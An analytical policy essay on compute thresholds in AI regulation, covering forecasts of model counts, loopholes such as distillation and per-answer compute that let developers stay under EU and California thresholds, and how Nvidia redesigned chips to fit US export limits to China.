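The research group Epoch AI estimated that about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and two were above 10^26 (cited in Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). Both numbers are now much too low. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would pass 10^25 in the coming months, so the total in December 2026 is probably at least 50. The count above 10^26 must have risen too, because with compute growing at least fourfold a year, a developer whose biggest run was 3 × 10^25 in April 2025 would have passed 10^26 within a year. The 10^23 guideline covers many more models. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?* reported in July 2025 that Epoch AI had found at least 201 models of that size, and another 126 that might qualify.

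Kumar and Manning forecast in three steps how many models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They used the 296 entries from 2017 to 2023 that have training compute estimates in Epoch AI's database of notable models.

1. They projected the total compute available for AI. One estimate had it growing 3.4-fold a year, while the database suggested 6.3-fold. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, which produces 4.1.
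2. They assumed that developers would spend 40% of this compute on training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to running models and to experiments.
3. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In past years a fairly stable pattern held, in which models ten times as large received roughly ten times as much compute in total. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took 90% of it. The simulation then drew models of each size until it had used up the compute.

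| Threshold | Middle estimate for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 81 models | 45 to 148 |

The most influential assumptions are the weighting in the first step, which Kumar and Manning call subjective, and the share of compute that goes to the largest model. If one developer uses half of all training compute, few others can train at that scale. If the largest run takes a twentieth, up to 20 developers could. Kumar and Manning expected more companies to compete at the top, so they favoured lower shares, which raise the count.

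These totals differ from the number of models that the EU will regulate because they include models that companies may release only in China, for example, and omit companies that modify somebody else's model heavily enough to become providers. The database also misses less prominent models, so the estimates may be too low. Kumar and Manning note that the rules may discourage companies from releasing models above a threshold, an effect their forecast leaves out. In principle, avoidance would therefore appear as a shortage of models just above 10^25 compared with the forecast. But the upper end of the forecast range is three times the lower end, so only a very large shortage would be visible.

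They also tried a threshold that moves with the field, covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. In the middle estimate, it would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year, so a regulator could plan its staffing. Developers would have more trouble planning because a rival's larger run could take their model out of scope, just as a rival's speed could change a trader's status under ESMA's order-lifetime test.

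### Which threshold is worth more to avoid?

None of these laws specifies the cost of compliance, so they can be compared only roughly with high-frequency trading rules. For most developers, crossing an AI threshold has smaller consequences than crossing Germany's message-rate threshold, which could force a trading firm to get a licence, but larger ones than crossing the EU's, which mostly added record-keeping.

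A small company near 10^25 FLOP has the most to gain from staying below the threshold. Suppose a European developer with a turnover of €60 million plans to train a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and release it under an open licence. Above the threshold, it needs a testing programme, a risk assessment for the whole EU, incident reporting and security good enough to prevent theft, and it could be fined up to a quarter of its turnover. If it cuts the training compute by a little over a sixth, it needs only a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. It is in a similar position to the firm averaging 78,000 messages a day.

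The leading laboratories have little reason to avoid any of the thresholds. California's legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law mostly obliges them to continue. Staying under 10^25 or 10^26 would mean giving up the large training runs their business depends on. In the condition for avoidance, C is small for them and A is very large.

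In the United States, the companies with the most reason to stay below 10^26 operations have revenue above $500 million but train models only as a sideline. A software company with billions in sales and one model at 1.1 × 10^26 would take on the full set of state duties, including yearly audits in Illinois from 2028, and could avoid them all by cutting the training run's compute by a tenth. A start-up with little revenue would gain almost nothing by doing the same.

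Few companies would hold down revenue to avoid the heavier duties. If those duties cost $3 million a year and a company kept 25 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit (both figures are invented), it would give up at most $12 million in sales to stay under the $500 million threshold. Only companies that would otherwise have revenue between $500 million and $512 million would benefit. Splitting the business would not avoid the duties either, because the test counts the combined revenue of all affiliates.

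Lowering compute is cheaper than lowering revenue. A developer may be able to cut its training compute by a sixth as easily as a trading firm can amend orders instead of replacing them, but that depends on how much capability the model loses.

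## Can a developer stay under a compute threshold without giving up capability?

A developer often can. Several methods make a model more capable with far less compute than a larger training run would take, and some of them use compute that doesn't count toward the thresholds. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four: training an existing model further, using an existing model to teach a new one, enlarging a trained model, and spending more compute on each answer. The European Commission later published counting rules that closed some of the gaps the paper identified but left others open.

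### What counts as training compute

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text using a huge collection of documents. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, selected set of data. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and training adjusts it towards those that score well. Some training data may be synthetic, meaning a model wrote it.

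The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to the cumulative compute used for training. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

| Counts towards 10^25 FLOP | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Exploratory research and failed experiments that only teach the staff something |
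| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
| Training any earlier model whose parameters the new model incorporates | Training a "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learns from |
| | Training helper models, such as one that scores answers during reinforcement learning |
| | Testing the model |

A developer can calculate the total from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For many language models it can instead use

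C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training run. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 8 trillion tokens, comes to 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Training it on 5% more text would take it over the threshold.

The Commission accepts estimates that are, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. Suppose a developer's training run takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, with chips working at 50% of peak speed. If the developer assumes 40%, its estimate is 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the 10^25 threshold. The real total is 25% higher than the estimate, which is within the margin. Choosing 40% to get under the threshold would be evasion, and the developer has to document its assumptions, but the Commission would find it hard to prove that the error was deliberate.

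California's rule is much shorter. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the compute counted toward the 10^26 threshold includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. The rule has no list of exceptions, margin of error, or provision on synthetic data or teacher models.

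### Training an existing model further

Pistillo and Villalobos report that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, and that it mostly refines abilities a model already has. There are exceptions, such as UL2R, a method that greatly improved models' performance on various tasks using between 0.1% and 1% of the original compute.

Reinforcement learning has produced larger gains, especially by training models to reason at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists an estimate that the first such models improved on tests like GPQA (graduate-level science questions) about as much as they would have with ten times more training compute. It also lists a 2023 estimate that individual techniques applied after pre-training usually had the same effect as using 5 to 30 times more compute. These figures come from particular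 tests, and Epoch AI considers the public data on compute used after pre-training too thin to establish a trend.

Both the EU and California count this compute when the original developer uses it, so a developer cannot stop a run at 9 × 10^24 operations, call the model finished and leave another 2 × 10^24 of training out of the total. A developer can still gain capability while staying under a threshold, because the threshold counts operations regardless of how much each one improves the model. For example, a developer at 9 × 10^24 that uses another 5% on a technique worth a fivefold increase in training compute ends up at 9.45 × 10^24. That is still below the EU's threshold of 10^25, but the model performs on some tasks like one trained with 4.5 × 10^25.

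Pistillo and Villalobos proposed that the United States count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original compute. They derived the figure from a known relationship between compute and a model's prediction error, under which 14.4% more compute reduces the error by 2%, the smallest change they considered statistically reliable. The weakness of this calculation is that it treats fine-tuning as if it were more pre-training. A method like UL2R needs at most 1% of the original compute, so it would never reach 15%. They aimed to catch developers that disguise a second large training run as fine-tuning, and their rule would do that, but so would a simple cumulative count.

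### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger teacher. The student can learn a task with far less compute than it would need to learn it from ordinary text. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation can reduce compute by up to about tenfold, but the experiments they cite vary widely. In one, students matched ordinary models with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. In another, the student needed 50 times less compute than its teacher. Most of these models were small by today's standards, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the researchers did not design the experiments to measure savings. Epoch AI points out that distillation makes existing capabilities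 cheaper but does not let a developer with the same maximum budget reach higher ones. It therefore suits companies that are catching up, and someone has to train the teacher first.

The largest gap in the EU's count is that it leaves out the compute used to train a teacher model. Suppose a company trains a student model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, using private data that took another 10^24 FLOP to generate with the teacher. The student's total is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, even if training the teacher took 5 × 10^25.

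Pistillo and Villalobos describe a more deliberate version, in which a company trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it and sells only the student. The Commission's guidelines, published later, make this riskier. They treat a model as being on the market if its developer uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product to others, and training the student might count as such a process. They also treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, and mention distillation among the techniques that blur the boundaries between models. On that reading, the student is a version of its teacher and shares its legal status. Yet the annex lets the provider leave the compute used to train the teacher out of the student's total. These passages are hard to reconcile, and a court could rule either way.

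A secret teacher model would help less in California, because training it makes the company a frontier developer whether or not it releases the model. But the company would not have to publish a report on the student.

If somebody else owns the teacher model, neither problem arises. In the EU, a company that buys answers from a competitor's model and trains on them must count the compute that produced those answers, because the data are private. But it will rarely know how much that was, since the competitor runs the chips.

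Pistillo and Villalobos suggest either covering every student model whose teacher is above the threshold or lowering the threshold tenfold for distilled models. The first option is better because a single correction factor would be too strict where distillation cuts compute by a factor of 2.5 and too lenient where it cuts compute by a factor of 50.

### Expanding one model or merging several

A developer can also add untrained parameters to a trained model and continue training. The larger model learns faster than it would from scratch because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos cite reductions in compute of 20% to 76%, depending on the technique. In one experiment, the expanded models needed about half the usual compute, and training the small starting model accounted for only 1% of the total.

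Merging combines the parameters of several trained models into one, for instance by averaging them. The Hyperdimensional newsletter post *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* describes how the Japanese company Sakana AI used an evolutionary search to merge freely available models. The merged model scored higher on benchmarks than each of the original models and needed very little new compute.

The Commission's guidelines address both methods by counting the compute used to produce any parameters that a model incorporates. Merging two models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP therefore produces one with a total of 1.2 × 10^25, although merging takes almost no compute. If anything, this total overstates the merged model's capability, since models trained on much the same data have probably learned much the same things.

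An expanded model can still fall below the threshold when an equally capable model trained from scratch would not. If training from scratch would take 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP and expansion saves half, the total is 8 × 10^24. Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore lower the EU threshold for expanded models from 10^25 to 5 × 10^24, or even 2 × 10^24. A lower threshold for this technique alone is difficult to justify, because a developer that halves its compute by choosing better training data gets an equally capable model at the same total, and nobody proposes a special threshold for that.

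A developer can stay under a per-model compute threshold by running several models side by side. Caputo (2025) notes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the EU's rules apply to "models", which may be a poor fit as systems and agents become important sources of risk. For example, a product that passes each question among five models, each trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, contains no model above the 10^25 threshold.

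### Spending more compute on each answer

A model can also do better if it works longer on a question, either writing out a long chain of reasoning or producing many candidate answers and picking the best. In one mathematics test that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, producing ten times as many answers helped as much as multiplying training compute by five. In a coding test, producing a thousand times as many answers helped as much as increasing training compute more than a hundredfold.

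They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute per answer generally makes up for about 100 times less training compute, after which the benefit flattens out. In mathematics and coding, extra compute per answer keeps helping beyond that point, probably because it is easier to check which candidate answer is right.

The thresholds exclude compute spent on answering users, except in the EU when the developer uses the answers as private training data. On these estimates, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could therefore perform like one trained with 10^26 and still be a factor of ten below the EU threshold.

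Cost limits this method. If an ordinary answer costs a tenth of a cent (an invented figure), one that uses a thousand times the compute costs a dollar. A company with millions of daily users could not afford to give everyone such answers, but someone who wants help with a single dangerous project could easily afford a few hundred. The method is therefore less useful for ordinary commercial products than for the dangerous uses that safety rules target.

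The compute a model needs at inference to reach a given score on the hardest GPQA questions falls about 3.2-fold a year, according to an estimate used in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). At that rate, an answer that takes a hundred times the normal compute today would take today's normal amount in about four years.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting extra compute per answer into an equivalent amount of training compute and adding it to the total. This would be very hard to apply because the same model would be above the threshold on one setting and below it on another, and users choose the setting when a model is freely downloadable. Caputo suggests monitoring the compute used for answering, along with data and new algorithms, as part of a wider set of indicators. That avoids the conversion, but developers would lose the advantage of a single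 number they can calculate before training starts.

### One model, two developers

The answer also depends on who does the later training. Suppose a company trains a model using 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and someone then trains it further using another 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

If the same company does both the original and the extra training, the result counts as one model with a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP under the Commission's guidelines, so the company takes on the systemic-risk duties unless it persuades the Commission otherwise. This applies even if the company released the first version in between or paid a contractor to do the extra training.

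If an unrelated firm does the later training, the one-third test for modified models applies instead. A third of 9 × 10^24 FLOP is 3 × 10^24, and the firm uses only 2 × 10^24, so it does not become a provider. The original developer is responsible only for the 9 × 10^24 FLOP model. As a result, nobody has systemic-risk duties for the modified model on the market, which was trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total.

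| Who does the further training | Comparison | Result under the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| The original developer, 2 × 10^24 | Total of 1.1 × 10^25 against 10^25 | Systemic-risk duties |
| A contractor for the original developer, 2 × 10^24 | Total of 1.1 × 10^25 against 10^25 | Systemic-risk duties for the original developer |
| An unrelated firm, 2 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 against 3 × 10^24 | No new duties for anyone |
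| An unrelated firm that cannot find out or estimate the original compute, 2 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 against 3.3 × 10^22 | The firm becomes a provider, with at least the ordinary duties for its modification |
| An unrelated firm, 4 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 against 3 × 10^24, then a total of 1.3 × 10^25 against 10^25 | The firm becomes a provider, probably with systemic-risk duties |

The fourth row follows from a fallback rule. When the modifying firm does not know and cannot estimate the original figure, the Commission substitutes the relevant legal threshold, which is 10^23 for a model without systemic risk. A developer that keeps its compute secret therefore makes compliance harder for companies that build on its model. The last row is less certain. The guidelines explicitly presume systemic risk only when the original model already had it, but the rule on incorporated parameters should add the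 original 9 × 10^24 to the firm's total.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's commentary, confirms that the one-third test never applies to the original developer. The Commission justified the fraction by saying it expected a modification that large to change a model significantly. It made the test relative because further training on the same data takes more compute for a larger model. It also acknowledged that few modifications currently reach a third and called the test mainly forward-looking. The extra training in the example is 22% of the original, above the 15% at which Pistillo and Villalobos expect a measurable general improvement and below the 33% at which the Commission assigns responsibility.

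Several unrelated firms could pass a model along, each adding a fifth to its training compute, without any of them becoming a provider. This resembles splitting trades among sister companies, except that the firms need not have planned it. If they did plan it, the guidelines offer some protection, because they do not treat a firm acting on the original developer's behalf as separate. The Commission judges this case by case, and control over the model's parameters may be an important factor. It could also use its power to designate a model below the threshold. But the guidelines have no equivalent of the CFTC's proposal to add up the trading of all companies under common control.

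California's gap is wider. With ten times the compute in the same example, one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25. The finished model appears to exceed 10^26, but neither company is a frontier developer, because neither has itself used that much compute on the model. California has no one-third test, so the second company could add 9 × 10^25, as much as the first, and still not be a frontier developer. California adds up the revenue of affiliated companies but has no such provision for their compute, so the text does not expressly stop a group from dividing a training run between two subsidiaries. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, to fine-tune a model already above its threshold.

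### When the number changes meaning by itself

Developers also need less compute each year to reach a given capability, for reasons unrelated to regulation. They choose better data, design better models and train them more efficiently, so a model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP today can do much more than one trained with the same compute in 2024. This drift raises the capability a developer can reach below the threshold, even if no one is trying to avoid the rule.

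Drift and arbitrage are hard to tell apart from outside. Hyperdimensional points out that developers want to cut compute costs whether or not a law mentions compute, whereas companies generally want to grow. A French employer who stays at 49 employees gives up the profit from extra staff, while a developer who trains the same model with half the compute saves money. The cost of avoiding the threshold (A) can therefore be negative in the condition for avoidance, C > A + E. A choice is not arbitrage if the developer would have made it without the rule, even if it takes the model below the threshold.

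Researchers disagree widely about how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling. Until recently, the most commonly quoted figure was a threefold fall each year, from a study of pre-training between 2012 and 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and included the training done after pre-training. For each level of capability, it fitted a line through the models that reached that level, each of which used less compute than any before it. The result was a fall of 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the lines were combined. It forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

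Epoch AI's best guess, based on a literature review, is that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Tadepalli's October 2026 estimate is lower, about 2.5-fold, with a range from roughly 1.5 to 7.5. He pooled one estimate of the compute needed to run a model with three estimates of the compute needed to train one, so his figure does not directly measure what a training threshold misses. He also found that existing estimates disagreed more about efficiency than about any other input, by a factor of ten.

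The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, 28 months before December 2026. The table shows how much compute it would now take to match a model that took 10^25 FLOP then, if each rate had held throughout.

| Yearly fall in compute for the same capability | Total fall over 28 months | Compute needed in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end for Epoch AI and MIRI) | 5-fold | 2 × 10^24 |
| 3-fold (older estimate) | 13-fold | 8 × 10^23 |
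| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 215-fold | 5 × 10^22 |
| 20-fold (MIRI's forecast) | 1,090-fold | 9 × 10^21 |

At tenfold a year, a model as capable as the ones that worried lawmakers in 2024 would now need less training compute than even the 10^23 operations at which the Commission starts to presume that a model is general-purpose. That is hard to believe of all a model's abilities. Epoch AI doubts its own figure for a similar reason. That rate would mean a millionfold gain in efficiency in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although their designs are not that different. Benchmarks may also exaggerate progress, because developers can train specifically for them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a test of general knowledge with the same training compute, and Epoch AI calculates from this a lower gain of 2 to 5 times a year. A rate in that range is the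 safest basis for policy, and it still implies that the threshold has lost most of its original meaning in little over two years.

Part of the measured drift comes from how researchers count compute. Epoch AI thinks that most of the efficiency gains may come from better data, including synthetic data and distillation. Estimates of training compute usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher model, as the Commission does, so a distilled model looks more efficient than it is. Distillation therefore adds to the measured drift, and it is also a legal loophole when a developer uses it to stay under the threshold.

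Some efficiency gains may depend on growth in compute itself. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it measured between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more at larger scale: the move from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If so, a developer that held its compute at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP for years would improve more slowly than the yearly rates suggest. The finding is tentative because the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP and the researchers extrapolated to 10^23. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is more consistent with gains from better data than from larger scale.

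Meanwhile, the largest training runs have moved further above the threshold. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports, they have grown more than 40-fold in 28 months. Because large runs have continued, the thresholds still identify the leading developers, but they miss smaller models that match what the leaders could do two years earlier. Caputo had warned in January 2025 of a different failure, that progress from larger pre-training runs might be ending and that thresholds built on it would fail.

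How much this matters depends on the purpose of the threshold. The EU Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise over time. By this standard, a model that matches the best of 2024 is no longer exceptional and may not need extra duties. But a model that could help somebody build a weapon in 2024 can still do so in 2026, even if newer models are much better. A rule meant to cover only the most advanced models could raise its threshold as those models improve. A rule meant to cover every model with a dangerous capability would have to lower its threshold every year, and would cover more and more small developers.

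### Have developers changed their behaviour?

The case that developers have responded to compute thresholds rests on incentives and what is technically possible. Pistillo and Villalobos describe potential loopholes but name no developer that used one to stay below a threshold. Hyperdimensional and Caputo make predictions. None of these works documents a company that chose the size of a training run because of a threshold. The evidence from Oslo and Milan is much stronger, because researchers there had records of every order before and after the fee.

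The cases that look most like avoidance have other good explanations. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 used around a fifth of the training compute of Grok 4, which came out about a month earlier and performed similarly. A company might do this to stay under a threshold or to save money, and Epoch AI does not mention a legal motive. The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 model within months using less compute, which Epoch AI attributes to general progress and possibly distillation. Hyperdimensional had already observed that American export controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to economise on chips.

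Developers often keep their compute figures secret. Epoch AI says that researchers often do not know how much compute went into a model, which is one reason estimates of drift vary so much. But withholding the figure from the public does not remove any duty in the EU, where a provider above 10^25 FLOP must report its total to the Commission to two significant figures and explain the calculation. Commercial secrecy explains why developers withhold the figure at least as well as regulation does.

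A developer can also keep a model out of the EU. Under the guidelines, it can avoid being the provider there by clearly ruling out use in the Union, including use inside other companies' products. If another company brings the model in anyway, that company becomes the provider and takes on the duties. A delayed or missing European release could therefore be a response to the threshold, but it could equally be a response to data protection law or copyright rules. On its own, it would be weak evidence that the developer was avoiding the threshold.

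Developers had a reason to release models before August 2025, because those models have two more years to comply. Under the guidelines, the extension applies throughout a model's life, and everything the same provider later develops from the same pre-training run counts as the same model. A company that released a model in July 2025 and kept improving it may therefore still be using the extra time. The broad definition that stops a developer from resetting its compute count also extends the transition period to later versions. An unusual number of releases in the weeks before the deadline would be a sign that developers rushed to qualify, though companies release models for many reasons.

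Bunching just under 10^25 FLOP would be difficult to detect. Only developers above the threshold must notify the Commission, so its own records omit models just below it. Outside estimates are rough, and even developers' own figures can be wrong by 30%, which is enough to hide a cluster between 8 and 10 × 10^24. The Commission could ask providers in that range for their technical documentation and check whether unusually many runs stopped just below the threshold. Developers who release openly licensed models have the most to gain from staying under the threshold, but the Commission could not check them this way because they need not keep such documentation below it.

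## What happened when chip export rules set performance limits?

There is much clearer evidence of how chip sellers respond to numerical limits than of how model developers do. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China according to their performance, and makers publish the performance of every chip they sell. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has responded with at least seven products that fall below one limit or another, several of them by 2% or less.

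### The first limits and the A800

Nvidia knew roughly where the limits would be before the public did. In a filing at the end of August 2022, it told investors that it now needed a licence to sell two data-centre chips to China, the A100 and the forthcoming H100. The requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and chip-to-chip speed.

In October the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, turned this into a general rule. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence for China if it reached both of two figures:

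- a processing score of 4,800, which is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation;
- a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) to and from other chips, not counting memory.

BIS reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial, so for most sellers reaching both figures amounted to a ban.

The processing score measures how much arithmetic a chip can do. Multiplying by bit length makes the scores comparable between chips that work with long numbers and chips that work with short ones. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and scores 4,992, so BIS had set the threshold 4% below it. The transfer rate matters because a large model doesn't fit on one chip. Developers spread training over thousands of chips, which have to exchange results at every step and sit idle when the connection is slow.

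A chip needed a licence only if it reached both figures, so a seller could avoid the requirement by lowering one. Nvidia kept the A100's processing score and cut its chip-to-chip link from 600 to 400 GB/s. It confirmed the modified chip, the A800, on 7 November 2022, a month after the rule and about ten weeks after the August letter. BIS had anticipated one workaround by also covering chips "programmable to have" the restricted transfer rate, but Nvidia stated that nobody could reprogram the A800 to exceed the limit. By March 2023 Nvidia was also selling the H800, a version of the H100 with its 900 GB/s link slowed in the same way.

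How much the slower links between chips delay training depends on how long the chips spend exchanging data. In an invented example, each training step takes 50 milliseconds of arithmetic and an exchange of 4 gigabytes. The exchange takes about 4 milliseconds at 900 GB/s and 10 at 400 GB/s, which makes the whole step about a tenth longer. Developers can avoid part of that delay by having chips compute while they exchange data, as DeepSeek did when it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 2024.

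### Performance density and the H20

Within a year, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that chips below its first limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", according to its explanation of the October 2023 revision, quoted in Export Compliance Daily. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the transfer rate as a criterion, so the A800 and H800 now needed a licence because of their processing scores alone.

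The revision also introduced performance density, which is the processing score (now called total processing performance, or TPP) divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Baker McKenzie explains that BIS wanted to stop buyers replacing one restricted chip with many smaller ones. If a seller replaces a chip of 800 mm² and 8,000 TPP with four chips of 200 mm² and 2,000 TPP each, every small chip is far below 4,800 TPP, but its density is still 10, the same as the original's. A density limit therefore works against splitting, as adding up affiliates' trading would have done under the CFTC's proposal.

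A data-centre chip now needed a licence, or in some cases a notice to the government, if it met any one of these conditions:

- a TPP of at least 4,800;
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6;
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

The analysis firm SemiAnalysis published details of three new Nvidia chips for China in November 2023, less than a month after BIS released the rule. Each chip fell just under a different limit. The H20 had a TPP of 2,368, the L20 a density of 3.14 and the L2 a TPP of 1,544.

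BIS treated gaming chips more leniently. A chip that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres was outside the control if its TPP was below 4,800, whatever its density. Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 4090, had a TPP of about 5,285. Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) describes a new exception that allowed exports of such cards after notice to the government. In December Nvidia instead released the RTX 4090 D for China, with 11% fewer computing units and a TPP of 4,707. The new card's density was far above the limits for data-centre chips, so its status depended on how Nvidia marketed it as well as on its TPP.

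BIS defended the short notice of its 2022 rule by arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. It gave 30 days' notice for its 2023 rule, but a week after the release Nvidia reported that the government had made the requirement effective immediately for Nvidia's main data-centre chips.

| Product | Limit it stayed under | Product's figure | Margin | Months from rule to product |
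|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 600 GB/s transfer rate (October 2022) | 464 | 23% | 1 |
| H800 | 600 GB/s transfer rate (October 2022) | 528 | 12% | 5 |
| H20 | 2,400 TPP; density of 3.2 (October 2023) | 2,368; 2.9 | 1%; 9% | 1 |
| L20 | 2,400 TPP; density of 3.2 (October 2023) | 1,912; 3.14 | 20%; 2% | 1 |
| L2 | 1,600 TPP (October 2023) | 1,544 | 4% | 1 |
| RTX 4090 D | 4,800 TPP, gaming chips (October 2023) | 4,707 | 2% | 2 |
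| RTX 6000D | 1,400 GB/s memory bandwidth (April 2025) | 1,398 | 0.1% | 3 |
| AMD MI325X | 21,000 TPP (January 2026) | 20,800 | 1% | Already on sale |
| H200 | 21,000 TPP (January 2026) | 15,832 | 25% | Already on sale |

The month counts end at the first public news of each product. The H20 reached customers about three months after that. The transfer rates for the A800 and H800 include the ordinary connection to the server (64 and 128 GB/s, respectively) because the rule counted all inputs and outputs.

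### What the H20 kept

The H20 used the same silicon die as the H100, with most of its arithmetic capacity switched off, which left it with about 15% of the H100's processing score. Since BIS no longer used the transfer rate as a criterion, Nvidia gave the H20 the full 900 GB/s link, more than twice as fast as the H800's. The H20 also had more memory than the H100 (96 gigabytes against 80) and could read it faster (4,000 GB/s against 3,350).

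Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its own memory, matters most when a finished model answers questions. The chip has to read essentially all of the model's parameters to write each word fragment. If the parameters take up 80 gigabytes, an H100 can read them about 42 times a second and an H20 about 50 times. SemiAnalysis therefore estimated that the H20 would be over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models, though it was poor for training them.

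In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chip makers that if they redesigned a chip around the performance limits in a way that enabled China to do AI, she would control its export the next day. The H20 nevertheless stayed on sale for more than a year.

### From the H20 ban to the H200 licences

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's filing, the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The 2023 limits had not covered these features. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for unsold stock and purchase commitments. In July it announced another card for China, the RTX 6000D. Reuters reported in August that the card had a memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s, just below the limit of 1,400.

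By then the government had changed its mind about the H20. Nvidia said in July that it expected to receive licences, and in August the administration agreed to grant them in return for 15% of the revenue from the sales. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to China, and AMD could sell the MI325X, for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of applications to export chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. More powerful chips, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, still face a presumption of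 denial.

Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a vendor's blog post, gives the MI325X a score of 20,800, which is 1% below the limit. The H20 has a similar margin because it was designed to fit an existing limit. AMD, however, launched the MI325X in 2024 without any such limit in view, and BIS, which names the chip as an example in its rule, later set the limit just above the chip's score. A small margin is therefore evidence of redesign only when the limit came before the chip.

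The January rule also makes redesign nearly useless. It covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, and the seller has to explain any change in a model's specifications since launch. The total processing power of a product shipped to China may not exceed half the total that American customers have received of that product. A chip made only for China, as the H20 was, has no American customers, so its allowance is zero. An independent American laboratory has to confirm the specifications, usually on a sample from each shipment, whereas the 2022 rule relied on the highest figure in the manufacturer's own manual or brochure.

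### What case-by-case review produced

According to House committee records, BIS approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, but the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a very small quantity had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). By then China had its own case-by-case import licensing. The first H200s arrived under it in August, and buyers had to keep most of their American allowance outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

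Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026 and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). These sales made up about 2% of its data-centre revenue, and its forecast for the following quarter assumes none.

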